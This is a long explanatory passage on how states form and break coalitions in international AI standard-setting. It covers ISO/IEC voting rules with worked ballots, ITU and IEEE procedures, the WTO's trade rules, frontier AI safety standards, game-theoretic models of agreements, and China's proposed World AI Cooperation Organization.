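# Building and Dividing Coalitions in International AI Standard-Setting

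## Who sets international AI standards and how they decide

International AI standards are agreed specifications, test methods and codes of practice for artificial intelligence. Standards bodies issue some of them through a formal procedure, and states adopt others directly. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Governments have also begun to negotiate frontier AI safety agreements, commitments between states about testing, limits or incident reporting for the most capable AI systems.

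States care who writes AI standards. A company whose product already meets a new standard does not have to redesign it, while a foreign competitor may have to start again. Similarly, a government whose rules formed the basis of the standard can leave those rules unchanged. But hardly any state can get a standard adopted alone, because standards bodies either give each country one vote or seek general agreement. Governments therefore work through coalitions, which are groups of states that coordinate their positions in a negotiation, with or without a treaty. The dominant states are chiefly the United States and China, and in some markets the European Union. They can use their markets, technology or aid to change what other states gain from joining a coalition. They recruit partners and try to win partners away from each other. Their success depends partly on the rules of the standards body.

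### Standards, declarations and treaties

ISO/IEC 42001 is a technical standard that lists what an organisation must have in place to manage its AI systems. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it complies. No country has to use the standard, but Singapore, for example, runs a national programme to promote it and accredit certifiers.

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable AI systems could cause serious harm and promised to cooperate. This political declaration contains no test that a model must pass and no penalty for a government that does nothing.

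The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it take on legal duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI systems are used. Domestic and regional laws, such as the EU's AI Act, are also binding, but only within one jurisdiction, where they also apply to foreign companies that sell there.

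Diplomats negotiate declarations and treaties, while engineers and company employees do most of the drafting of technical standards. Content from one kind of text can still end up in another. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new legislation increasingly builds those frameworks into reporting duties.

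### How an ISO/IEC standard passes

Most formal work on technical AI standards takes place in Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of a joint committee run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national standards organisations. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017. It covers AI in general and guides other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their own fields, such as health informatics and railways. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab is the subcommittee's chair until the end of 2027. The European Commission, the OECD, the WTO and several other standards bodies have liaison status, which lets them see documents and take part in drafting but not vote.

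The voters are national bodies, one per country. The US body is ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, and China's is part of the state market regulator. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts at the SC 42 plenary of April 2026 (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

ISO (2026) told its members in May that a single rulebook for ISO and IEC would come into force on 5 October, replacing the older directives and their separate supplements. The new text, Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), still divides the national bodies on each committee into participating members (P-members) and observers (O-members). Participating members must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. A participating member that misses a required ballot and does not answer a reminder satisfactorily becomes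 an observer, and must wait twelve months before it can ask to return. Observers may comment and attend meetings. A national body that belongs to neither group may still vote on the committee's near-final drafts.

A standard begins with a proposal from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee or certain liaison organisations. The ballot normally lasts twelve weeks, and two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support the proposal. A negative vote without a written reason does not count. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those voting yes must also nominate experts to do the work; in a smaller committee, at least four must do so. A proposer therefore needs some allies who will commit staff as well as a vote.

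The project then goes to a working group. Participating members and liaison organisations appoint its experts, most of whom serve in a personal capacity rather than as delegates. The proposer nominates a project leader, whom the committee appoints to manage the drafting. The group works by consensus.

When the working group has a text, the secretariat circulates it as a committee draft for at least eight weeks. National bodies submit comments on the draft but do not vote. The committee's chair, who has no vote and must put national loyalty aside, decides whether the members have reached consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues by an important part of the interests concerned. This does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders must try to resolve sustained opposition, but they can proceed if they fail. If it is unclear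 whether consensus exists, a two-thirds vote of participating members can settle the question. The chair can also skip the committee draft, in cooperation with the secretariat and the project's leaders. This discretion is one reason states contest these posts.

The text that emerges is the enquiry draft, and it goes to every national body for a twelve-week vote. It passes if it meets two conditions:

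- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those from countries outside the committee, are against.

Neither count includes abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments. If the draft passes and needs no technical change, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it, usually into a final draft, which all national bodies have six weeks to vote on under the same two conditions. Nobody may make technical changes after that. A project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months lapses automatically, although a full International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

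### A worked ballot

Suppose a committee has 36 participating members. Four abstain, 23 vote for an enquiry draft and nine vote against, and no other country votes. Support among participating members is 23 out of 32, or 71.9 per cent, which is enough. But the nine negative votes are 28.1 per cent of all votes cast, so the draft fails, though small changes in the voting would let it pass.

| Change | Participating members, for and against | Support among them | Votes against, of all cast | Result |
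|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 to 9 | 71.9% | 9 of 32 (28.1%) | Fails |
| One opponent votes yes | 24 to 8 | 75.0% | 8 of 32 (25.0%) | Passes |
| Two opponents abstain | 23 to 7 | 76.7% | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | Passes |
| Four countries outside the committee vote yes | 23 to 9 | 71.9% | 9 of 36 (25.0%) | Passes |

When only participating members vote, the limit of one quarter against is the stricter condition because it requires 75 per cent support. The two-thirds condition matters when outside countries vote for the draft and lower the share of votes against. If participating members split 21 to 11, the draft fails however many outside countries support it, because 21 out of 32 is only 65.6 per cent. Outside countries can also defeat a draft that most participating members support. A result of 25 to 7 passes, but two outside votes against bring the opposition to 9 out of 34, or 26.5 per cent,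 and the draft fails.

A state can block a standard with a little over a quarter of the votes. To pass one, it can seek support among countries that took no part in the drafting, or persuade an opponent to abstain, which may be easier for that government to defend at home than voting yes.

Committees use a Technical Specification, a lesser document than an International Standard, when a subject is still developing. It skips the enquiry ballot, which changes who votes, and needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members voting, so a vote of 23 to 9 would pass it. ISO and IEC also allow competing Technical Specifications on the same subject, provided that none conflicts with an existing International Standard. Rival groups of states could therefore each publish their own text, whereas a full standard would force them to agree on one. When two committees run a project jointly,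 ISO now counts the participating members of both in the enquiry and approval ballots. Previously, only those of the lead committee counted towards approval.

### ITU and IEEE

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states, represented by government delegations. Companies and universities can join its technical work, but with fewer rights. Its study groups draft standards, called Recommendations, and try to approve them by consensus. For most technical subjects, a study group consents to a draft, and the secretariat then puts it out for comment. The draft becomes a Recommendation if nobody raises a substantive objection.

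Approval at ITU can be quick. ITU records that Study Group 21 consented to Recommendation F.748.44, on benchmarks for AI models, on 24 January 2025, and that it was approved on 16 March, 51 days later. At ISO, the enquiry ballot alone takes 84 days. The comparison somewhat overstates ITU's speed, because work on the draft had begun in an earlier study period. Still, a sponsor at ITU has to avoid objections from other governments rather than win a two-thirds majority, and it is easy for a government with little interest in the subject to stay silent.

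The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which countries have no vote. Each of its standards projects gives one vote either to each participating individual or to each participating company or other organisation. A standard needs at least 75 per cent of the voting group to return ballots, and at least 75 per cent of those voting yes or no to approve it. The IEEE's AI standards include IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. Governments can influence these standards only through companies and experts, which gives countries with many large technology firms an initial advantage.

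### Why voluntary standards bind in practice

The strongest legal support for international standards comes from trade law. Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires governments to use relevant international standards, including those about to be completed, as a basis for mandatory technical rules for products. The duty does not apply where the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* lists national security and the protection of human health or safety among such objectives. Following the international standard gives a government some protection, because its rule is then presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

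The WTO duty to base regulations on international standards decided a 2002 dispute between Peru and the European Union. The EU had allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines". Peru, which sold another species, complained that an international food standard permitted the name with a qualifier. Peru won, and the EU changed its rule.

It is less clear whether AI rules would fare the same way. The agreement covers goods, but customers mostly reach advanced AI models over the internet as a service, which falls under different, looser trade rules. Governments can also present nearly any rule on frontier AI as a matter of national security. The agreement probably has more force over AI in medical devices, cars and machinery.

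The WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not list approved standards bodies. Instead, a WTO committee has set out six principles for developing international standards, including openness, transparency and consensus. ISO and IEC present their procedures as a way to meet these principles. A body with a closed membership would have trouble claiming that its texts are international standards.

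Public procurement works more directly, because a ministry that writes a standard into a tender makes compliance a condition of the sale. States that belong to the WTO's separate agreement on government procurement have promised to base their technical specifications on international standards where these exist and are appropriate. Private customers and insurers can ask for the same certificates even when no law requires them.

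Legislators can also refer to a standard instead of writing the technical detail themselves. The EU does this through its own standards, some of which draw on ISO/IEC texts. Chinese officials regard this route as proof of influence. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), China has led work on 78 such standards. It was the lead author of ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 standard on data quality. Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, quotes a senior official of a Chinese standards institute as saying that EU bodies have adopted this standard as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. This is one side's account, given at a government press conference, and Fu does not identify the EU bodies or the documents in which they adopted it. If the account is accurate, European companies are showing that they comply with European law partly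 by using a standard whose development China led.

### Standards for frontier models

A safety standard for frontier models would have to specify how to test them, which test results are too dangerous, and what a developer must report when something goes wrong. International standards so far do little of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most AI risk management standards predate frontier AI and address narrow systems built for one kind of task.

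Testing is hard because testers must work out what a model could help a determined person do. They have to decide which attack to consider, which tasks to use as a proxy for it, and how hard to push the model before concluding that it cannot help. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argues that frontier developers often use far more sophisticated threat modelling than other AI companies, and that the planned American testing standard should reflect the difference. The Forum represents those developers, which would naturally prefer a standard that resembles their existing practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* agrees that the older standards fit badly, but adds that the new safety practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

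Capability thresholds for AI models are set mainly in company documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies. The policies it studied set thresholds such as the point at which a model could help someone develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research, and they commit the company to test whether a model is getting close. Nine of the twelve companies are American or American-owned, and none is Chinese. A standard that codified current practice would therefore be based largely on American companies' policies.

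Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining clear, measurable thresholds of acceptable risk and explaining how these guide their decisions, according to *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). There is no agreed number for these thresholds. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) treats the baseline for such judgements as an open question and holds that the acceptable balance of risk and benefit needs public discussion. A committee of engineers can standardise a measurement, but it has no particular authority to decide how much risk of catastrophe a society should accept.

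AI companies' incident reporting practices vary. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI described formal response plans with escalation thresholds, but the institute found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and finds incident reporting channels in only some of the frameworks. It suggests that the frameworks and standards could reinforce each other.

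ITU has published the most directly relevant international texts so far, and they deal more with quality than with danger. Its Recommendation F.748.44, *Assessment criteria for foundation models: Benchmark* (2025), concerns foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that users can adapt to many tasks. It sets out requirements and evaluation methods so that buyers can compare results for different models and choose between them. According to its contents list, one part covers the elements of a benchmark (the capabilities to test, the datasets, the method and the tool), another sets requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, and a third describes automated and manual evaluation. No heading concerns dangerous capabilities or a level at which a developer should hold a model back. A very capable model could do well under every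 heading even though its capabilities also make it more dangerous.

A companion Recommendation, F.748.77, followed in December 2025. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models: General* (2025) describes the workflow of an assessment, and ITU lists security among its criteria, along with accuracy and interactivity.

SC 42 is moving towards safety testing more slowly. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its failures) for generative AI that takes text prompts and returns text. Singapore's agencies call the project the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. F.748.44, which ITU had approved a year earlier, casts doubt on that claim, although its headings do not mention red teaming. ISO also lists the project as a Technical Specification, not a full International Standard, and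 says that its quality assessment "encompasses safety". The proposal was at the ballot stage in June 2025, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, a Serbian catalogue entry. Its German counterpart, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, dates the start of the project to September of that year. The working group has since prepared a draft, which has not yet reached a final vote.

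A broader project is at an even earlier stage. FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) reports that SC 42 has a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, and that its editor is Gealy, of the French non-profit SaferAI. A preliminary item carries no commitment to publish, and under the new rules it lapses if it has not become a formal proposal within 24 months.

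The project that most closely matches the need is national. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants to an American effort to write a risk management framework for frontier AI. The framework would cover the whole risk management process for risks peculiar to frontier AI, including advanced cyber and biological threats. The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum publicly supports the project. The framework would not bind other countries, but ANSI is a voting member of SC 42 and could later propose the finished text there. The proposal would then need approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and experts from at least five countries willing to work on it.

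## Why coalitions form, hold or collapse

The American framework for managing frontier AI risks could lose a vote at SC 42 even if every government there wanted a standard, because some may prefer a different text. An agreement to hold back dangerous models would face a different obstacle, because a government gains from other countries' restraint whether or not it restrains its own developers. Game theorists have a simple model for each situation. They list each state's choices and assign a number, the payoff, to what each state gets from every combination.

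### Agreeing on one standard

Suppose two states, Alpha and Beta, must each adopt standard A or standard B. Alpha's companies already use A, and Beta's already use B. If the two states adopt different standards, their products do not work together and neither benefits.

| | Beta adopts A | Beta adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha adopts A | Alpha 4, Beta 2 | 0 each |
| Alpha adopts B | 0 each | Alpha 2, Beta 4 |

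*Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990) calls a case like this a "dilemma of common aversions", in a chapter first published in 1982. Both states want to avoid ending up with different standards, but they disagree about which standard to share. Either common standard is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its own choice alone. If the states choose without talking, they may well choose different standards. In the equilibrium where each state picks at random, each chooses its favourite two times in three. Their choices then match in only four cases out of nine, and each state gets 1.33 on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's favourite. Both states therefore have a reason to negotiate, but each will push for its own favourite because that would give it 4 instead of 2.

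States have this dispute before they adopt a standard because adoption largely settles it. Once both states use A, Beta's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it switched to B alone. Cheating secretly would not help Beta either, since a common standard is useful only when others can rely on it. Stein therefore considers such arrangements self-enforcing. He gives the example of the rule that pilots who fly between countries must speak enough English to talk to a control centre. An airline that ignored this rule would mainly endanger its own aircraft, so the rule does not need an inspectorate to enforce it.

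A state can still abandon a standard openly to force a change. Suppose the standard will last ten years and the payoffs are annual. If Beta accepts A at once, it gets 2 a year, or 20 in all. If it refuses for four years and Alpha then gives in, Beta gets nothing for four years and 4 in each of the remaining six, or 24 in all. Beta gains by refusing if Alpha gives in in less than five years. If the standard would last only two years, Beta would gain nothing by holding out for even one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) shows with a formal model that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but also gives states a reason to bargain harder and delay, because they will live with the terms for longer.

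Moving first is another way to win. If Alpha's companies have sold so many products using A that Alpha cannot realistically switch, Beta must choose between a payoff of 2 and a payoff of 0. Stein finds this kind of pre-emption in the history of shortwave radio. International meetings assigned parts of the spectrum to particular uses, and governments could then claim and register any free frequency. The Soviet Union searched the band for unused frequencies and broadcast on them. This worked until the band filled up and developing countries that had arrived late demanded planned allocation. A standard enforces itself only if the losing side still gets something from it, and some of these countries preferred interference on a shared frequency to having no frequency at all.

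In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argued that disputes of this sort were typical of global communications, including broadcasting and telecommunications. In his account, the states disagreed about which of several efficient arrangements to choose, rather than failing to find one that would benefit everyone. Any change from one of these arrangements that helped one state would hurt another. He attributed the outcomes to the states' interests and relative power. In the model, a dominant state may be able to commit first, exclude a state that would support B, or change the payoffs by bringing in another subject.

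The states could reach a less one-sided result by alternating, using A for one technology and B for the next, so that each averages 3. Alpha could also get A and pay Beta 1, which again leaves each with 3. Neither solution works if the states care only about their lead over each other. Beta trails by 2 under A but is level with Alpha if the talks fail, so it would rather let them fail. Alpha would reject B for the same reason, and an equal split would give neither a lead. Stein concludes that states that think this way have no common interest on which to base an agreement. American and Chinese officials may come close to this attitude on some AI questions, but the model cannot measure how close.

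Much also depends on the assumption that incompatible standards give each side a payoff of zero. That assumption suits a plug or a radio protocol. Two countries could certify AI management systems under different standards and lose much less, so they would have less reason to agree. Even where countries would follow a common test method for AI models without outside enforcement, a duty to hold back models that fail the test would still need to be enforced.

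### When restraint is costly

Suppose ten identical states can each restrain an activity that harms all of them. A state that restrains itself gives up 5 and provides a benefit of 2 to every state, including itself. If it acts alone, it loses 3 overall. If all ten act, each receives 20, gives up 5 and is left with 15. But any one of them could stop and be left with 18, because it would still receive 2 from each of the other nine and would give up nothing.

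Barrett (1999) stresses in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no third party can effectively enforce agreements between countries. States are free not to join, and a member can usually withdraw by giving notice. An agreement on costly restraint therefore also has to be self-enforcing, which is much harder to achieve for this kind of agreement.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, set out the usual method for finding out which agreements survive. Each state first decides whether to join. The members then act as a single player and choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if it meets two conditions:

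- Internal stability: no member would get more by leaving.
- External stability: no outsider would get more by joining.

When *k* states restrain themselves, each member gets 2*k* − 5 and each outsider gets 2*k*. Two members would get −1 each, so both would do better if neither showed restraint. Three is the smallest number of members who are better off than if none of them showed restraint.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten | What a single state would do |
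|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | An outsider joins and gets 1 instead of 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 | Nobody moves |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 | A member leaves and gets 6 instead of 3 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 | 105 | A member leaves and gets 12 instead of 9 |
| 10 | 15 | none | 150 | A member leaves and gets 18 instead of 15 |

The agreement of three holds because each member knows that if it left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and it would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider receives 6 and would get only 3 by joining as the fourth member. With four or more members, a state could leave without ending the agreement, because the remaining states would still find restraint worthwhile. The stable agreement therefore produces 45 of a possible 150.

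Even a coalition of three states may not form, because the first two to sign gain nothing until a third joins. If a treaty takes effect only after a minimum number of states ratify it, the first states can sign without having to act alone.

Carraro and Siniscalco describe the decision to join as a game of chicken. Every state wants the agreement to exist but would rather be one of the seven that do not contribute to it. The ten states could form 120 groups of three, all equally stable. Much of the negotiation may therefore be about which three have to join.

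Adding states makes the shortfall worse. With 100 states and the same costs and benefits, three would still form the stable agreement, but they would achieve only 3 per cent of the possible gain instead of 30. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) finds with two more elaborate models that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. In *Modesty pays*, Finus (2004) likewise reports that, under a large set of assumptions about costs and damage, few states sign and they improve only slightly on having no agreement.

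Cooperation can be hardest where it would do the most good. If each state's restraint gave every state only 0.8, an agreement would need seven members to be worthwhile, and those seven would achieve a total gain of 21 out of a possible 30. If restraint gave every state 4, two members would be enough, but they would achieve only 70 out of a possible 350. The larger benefit makes a small group willing to continue alone, so others can leave without consequences. Barrett reaches a similar result by arguing that larger gains require harsher penalties against free riders, and that harsh penalties are often not credible because they also hurt the states that impose them.

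### Enlarging the agreement

If a fourth member joined, the three existing members would each gain 2, or 6 in total, while the newcomer would lose 3. The three could together pay the newcomer a little over 3 and still have almost 2 each, instead of 1. But each of the original three could then get 6 by leaving while the others continued.

Payments therefore enlarge the agreement only if the states making them have bound themselves to stay. For example, three committed states could each pay 7, enough to give 3 to each of the other seven, and all ten would restrain themselves. The payers would end up with 8 each and the recruits with 18. An earlier paper, Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993), draws the same conclusion from a model of pollution, in which payments financed by the coalition itself can bring in every country, but only with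 some form of commitment. The difficulty is explaining why a state would bind itself to the less attractive role. It might do so if it cared more about the problem than others did, or expected nobody else to act.

A club benefit, which only members receive, can hold a coalition together. With four or more members, a state that leaves saves 5 and loses the 2 that its own restraint gave it, for a net gain of 3. If membership also brings a benefit worth more than 3, no member wants to leave and every outsider wants to join. A coalition of all ten states is then stable, and no state has to commit itself in advance. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest linking environmental talks to cooperation on technology, provided that little of the technology leaks to non-members.

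The value of the benefit may depend on how many states share it. If members divide a fixed sum of 23 instead of receiving a fixed amount each, seven members get about 3.3 each, which is enough to keep them. An eighth member would reduce the share to about 2.9, so no eighth state joins. Existing members may also exclude states that want to join. Carraro and Siniscalco find that this can be the members' best choice when the benefit is a technological lead over competitors, because the lead shrinks as more countries acquire it. *Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement (2018)* reaches a more optimistic result with a model in which members receive additional benefits and any internally stable coalition expands to include every country. The two results differ partly in what membership offers, and a state designing a club has to know whether the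 club's benefit loses value when shared.

Members can also try to punish states that stay out. Barrett treats deterring states from staying out as the main problem in designing a treaty, and argues that people often confuse it with compliance. A member that cheats could normally gain no more than it would as a non-member, so a penalty large and credible enough to keep states in the agreement will also deter smaller breaches. A good record of compliance may therefore mean very little, since the states may have promised only what they would have done anyway.

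Full membership can be equally misleading. Suppose members can credibly impose a loss of at most 1 on a non-member. They cannot deter a state from leaving an agreement on full restraint, because it would gain 3 by leaving. If each state instead promises slightly less than a third of full restraint, the gain from leaving is slightly less than 1, and the threat is enough to deter it. All ten states join, and the total is just under 50. This is a little better than the 45 from three states that practise full restraint, although every member does far less than would be best for all. Barrett calls such treaties "broad but shallow" and considers them sensible for some problems.

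### Pivotal members and minimal majorities

Every member of the three-state agreement is pivotal, because the agreement fails if any one of them leaves. A member gets 1 by staying and 0 after leaving, so an offer of slightly more than 1 will persuade it to leave. The other two then stop cooperating, so a side payment of little more than 1 destroys benefits worth 45. Offers made on the condition that a state stays out of a rival grouping can work similarly.

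None of the seven outsiders would want to make that payment, since each would lose the 6 it receives from the agreement. The opponent has to be a state that the agreement harms, perhaps one outside the group of ten. So small a payment would be enough only if nobody made a counter-offer. The other two members would lose 1 each, so together they could offer nearly 2 to keep their partner. The outsiders would lose 42 in total, but each would prefer the others to pay.

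An agreement of ten held together by a club benefit of 4 is much harder to break. A member gets 19 by staying and 18 by leaving, so a payment of slightly over 1 is again enough to make it leave, but the other nine would keep to the agreement. Even if seven members left, the remaining three would still find restraint worthwhile. An opponent would have to pay for at least eight departures instead of one, and could not stop those states from rejoining once the payments ended.

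In the restraint model, the stable coalition has only three members because outsiders refuse to join, even though the members would welcome a fourth. William Riker, an American political scientist, gave a different reason for limits on coalition size in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). His "size principle" holds that coalitions tend to be just large enough to win. Suppose that nine states decide by simple majority how to divide 90 among themselves. Five states can take 18 each and leave the other four with nothing. A sixth partner would reduce each share to 15 without adding anything, so the five have a reason to keep it out.

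Riker assumed that the winners gain only what the losers lose, that members can divide the winnings freely, and that everyone knows how everyone else will act. He expected larger coalitions where information was poor, since a leader who is unsure of some partners will recruit extra ones. The first assumption fits a contest for a committee chair better than a technical standard, which usually becomes more valuable as more countries use it. Even so, the sponsor of a draft has a reason to stop recruiting once it has enough votes, because each additional supporter may demand a change to the text or a favour elsewhere.

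A sponsor with a determined rival will probably want more votes than it strictly needs. In the ISO ballot worked through earlier, a draft needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. An opponent can defeat a draft with exactly 24 supporters by changing one vote, but has to change three if the draft has 26. The two extra supporters also weaken the bargaining position of the others, because no single government can then defeat the draft by voting no.

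### Large markets and rival standards

The models so far give every state the same weight. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner, another American political scientist, instead defines great powers by the size of their domestic markets, and at the time he counted the United States and the European Union. Governments prefer international rules that resemble their own. A government with a large market can more easily refuse a foreign standard, and foreign companies often adopt its rules so that they can sell there. Drezner therefore argues that effective international regulation depends above all on agreement between the great powers. He predicts the outcome from two kinds of conflict.

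| Conflict among the great powers | Conflict between great powers and other states | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Harmonised standards, which most states adopt |
| Low | High | Club standards, which the great powers write in a small body and press others to accept |
| High | Low | Rival standards, for which each great power recruits supporters |
| High | High | Sham standards, which states sign but do not enforce |

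Drezner uses international financial codes as one of his examples of club standards. The large economies agreed on rules in bodies with few members and then used pressure and inducements to spread them. Genetically modified food is his example of rival standards, since the United States and the European Union kept different rules and each looked for support abroad.

The Alpha and Beta model helps explain why large markets produce rival standards. Suppose each state can now earn 2.5 by using its own standard at home, even if the other does not adopt it. With this outside option, neither state will accept the other's standard for a payoff of 2. Without a payment between them, they keep separate standards and earn 5 in total, although a common standard would earn them 6. Alpha could secure agreement on A by paying Beta between 0.5 and 1.5, since both would then have at least 2.5. If each state's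 outside option rises above 3, no payment can make both better off with a common standard. A small state has a much weaker outside option, so it will usually have to adopt one large market's standard or support both.

Drezner's account works better for rules that companies must meet before they can sell something. A great power can exclude those who refuse from its market, which makes market access a club benefit. The account is less helpful for costly restraint, where a third country could benefit without taking part even if two great powers might agree completely. Market size also brings no extra votes at ISO, so a large economy still has to win over smaller ones there. Drezner also treats governments' preferences as largely fixed by the costs to their own industries, but a negotiation can change what those industries want.

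### What happens when the assumptions change

The restraint model has ten identical states. Real states differ greatly, but adding differences to the model is not enough by itself to make large agreements stable. A dominant state that gained 6 from each act of restraint would restrain itself without any agreement, because it would lose only 5 by doing so. The others would then benefit without restraining themselves. Smaller differences do not necessarily help. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled two types of country, one more sensitive to pollution than the other, and found that the difference did not enlarge the stable coalition, which was very small when it existed at all. Carraro and Siniscalco cite simulations with unequal countries that also largely confirm the pessimistic results, although they also note that payments then require less commitment.

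Domestic politics can also affect whether a member stays in a coalition. A member with a payoff of 1 has only a small incentive to stay, and that total doesn't show how costs and benefits are divided within the country. If one industry bears the whole cost of 5 while the benefits reach the public in small amounts, the industry has much more reason to lobby than anyone else. A change of government could then have the same effect as a foreign side payment. *Stable International Agreements on Transfrontier Pollution with Ratification Constraints* (Currarini and Tulkens, 2004) adds the requirement that an agreement obtain approval at home. In the coordination model, too, "Beta" may contain some companies that own patents in A and others that own patents in B, so Alpha may have allies inside the state it is bargaining with.

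The most optimistic objection to the basic restraint model is that its states meet only once, while real governments deal with one another for decades. Suppose that all ten states restrain themselves every year and threaten to abandon the agreement permanently after a single breach. A state that breaks the agreement gains 3 in the first year and loses 15 in every later year. It would do this only if it valued a payoff next year at less than a sixth of the same payoff this year, so full cooperation looks easy under these assumptions.

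The threat is weak because, once one state has left, the other nine get 13 each if they carry on without it and nothing if they carry out the threat. They therefore have good reason to renegotiate and keep the agreement going. Barrett argues that real treaties can be renegotiated in this way and often are. Once a model allows for this, repeated meetings can no longer guarantee full cooperation among three or more states, though they may achieve more than a single meeting would. The same objection applies to models in which any departure automatically ends the agreement. Under that rule all ten would stay, since each would lose 15 by leaving, but if one left anyway, the other nine could gain by changing the rule. Carraro and Siniscalco raise the option of writing the rule into the treaty, which might make it more believable.

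Most actual negotiations also contain both of the problems that the two models separate, and Fearon objects to classifying an issue as one or the other. States can nearly always write an agreement in several ways, and they have to choose one before they can enforce it. They make offers over months or years and conceal the least they would accept. A two-by-two table cannot represent any of this. Enforcing a burdensome limit still differs from enforcing a common plug standard, but Fearon's criticism means that a safety agreement could fail over its terms before free riding becomes an issue.

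Finally, the basic model of restraint allows only one agreement, and states that reject it must act alone. Carraro and Siniscalco report that when states in a simple model of climate negotiations can reject one agreement and form another, several coalitions appear, sometimes of different sizes, and none ever includes every state. They suggest that negotiators should perhaps aim for two or more agreements instead of one, but call the extension to unequal countries very preliminary. However, an agreement among all states can be stable if states consider all the later departures and regroupings that their own exit might cause.

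## Recruiting members with aid, training and access to technology

Governments can recruit countries to an AI standard or safety agreement by offering side payments, such as money, training, chips or access to an advanced model. Benefits available only to members, called club benefits, give countries a reason to stay, but several current offers from Beijing and Washington do not require countries to join anything. The effect of an offer also depends on which countries receive it first.

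### Whom to approach first

James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar at Harvard Business School, examined the order in which to recruit allies in *Sequencing to Build Coalitions* (1996). In his method, the negotiator starts by identifying the party whose agreement matters most and is hardest to get. The negotiator then asks whose example or advice would sway that party, and who would sway those people, working backwards to someone worth approaching now. An early recruit may therefore matter more for the others who will follow it than for its own vote.

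In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush won authorisation from the UN Security Council to use force against Iraq. Only afterwards did he ask Congress, where he was less sure of approval. By the time Congress voted in January, opposing him also meant opposing an international coalition with troops already in the field. The Senate approved by 52 votes to 47.

The order in which a sponsor recruits countries also affects how much aid it must give. Suppose it needs four countries. A regional leader wants 4 units of aid to join. Its three neighbours want 2 each if the sponsor asks them first, but would follow the leader for nothing. Starting with the neighbours costs 10 units in all, and starting with the leader costs 4. The leader may realise this, however, and demand up to 10, since its signature saves the sponsor from paying the others. The sponsor can limit that demand if the neighbours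 would also follow a second country, or if it conceals which countries would follow the leader.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest effort to recruit partners on AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed on 26 July 2025 at an annual AI conference in Shanghai. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide, and as a way to practise multilateralism. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* quotes President Xi Jinping giving a further reason, that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The newspaper takes this as a criticism of American controls on chips.

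For almost a year no government publicly joined. *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that none had formally announced its membership before 16 July 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Kenya. Because they signed together, no government had to join first without knowing whether others would follow.

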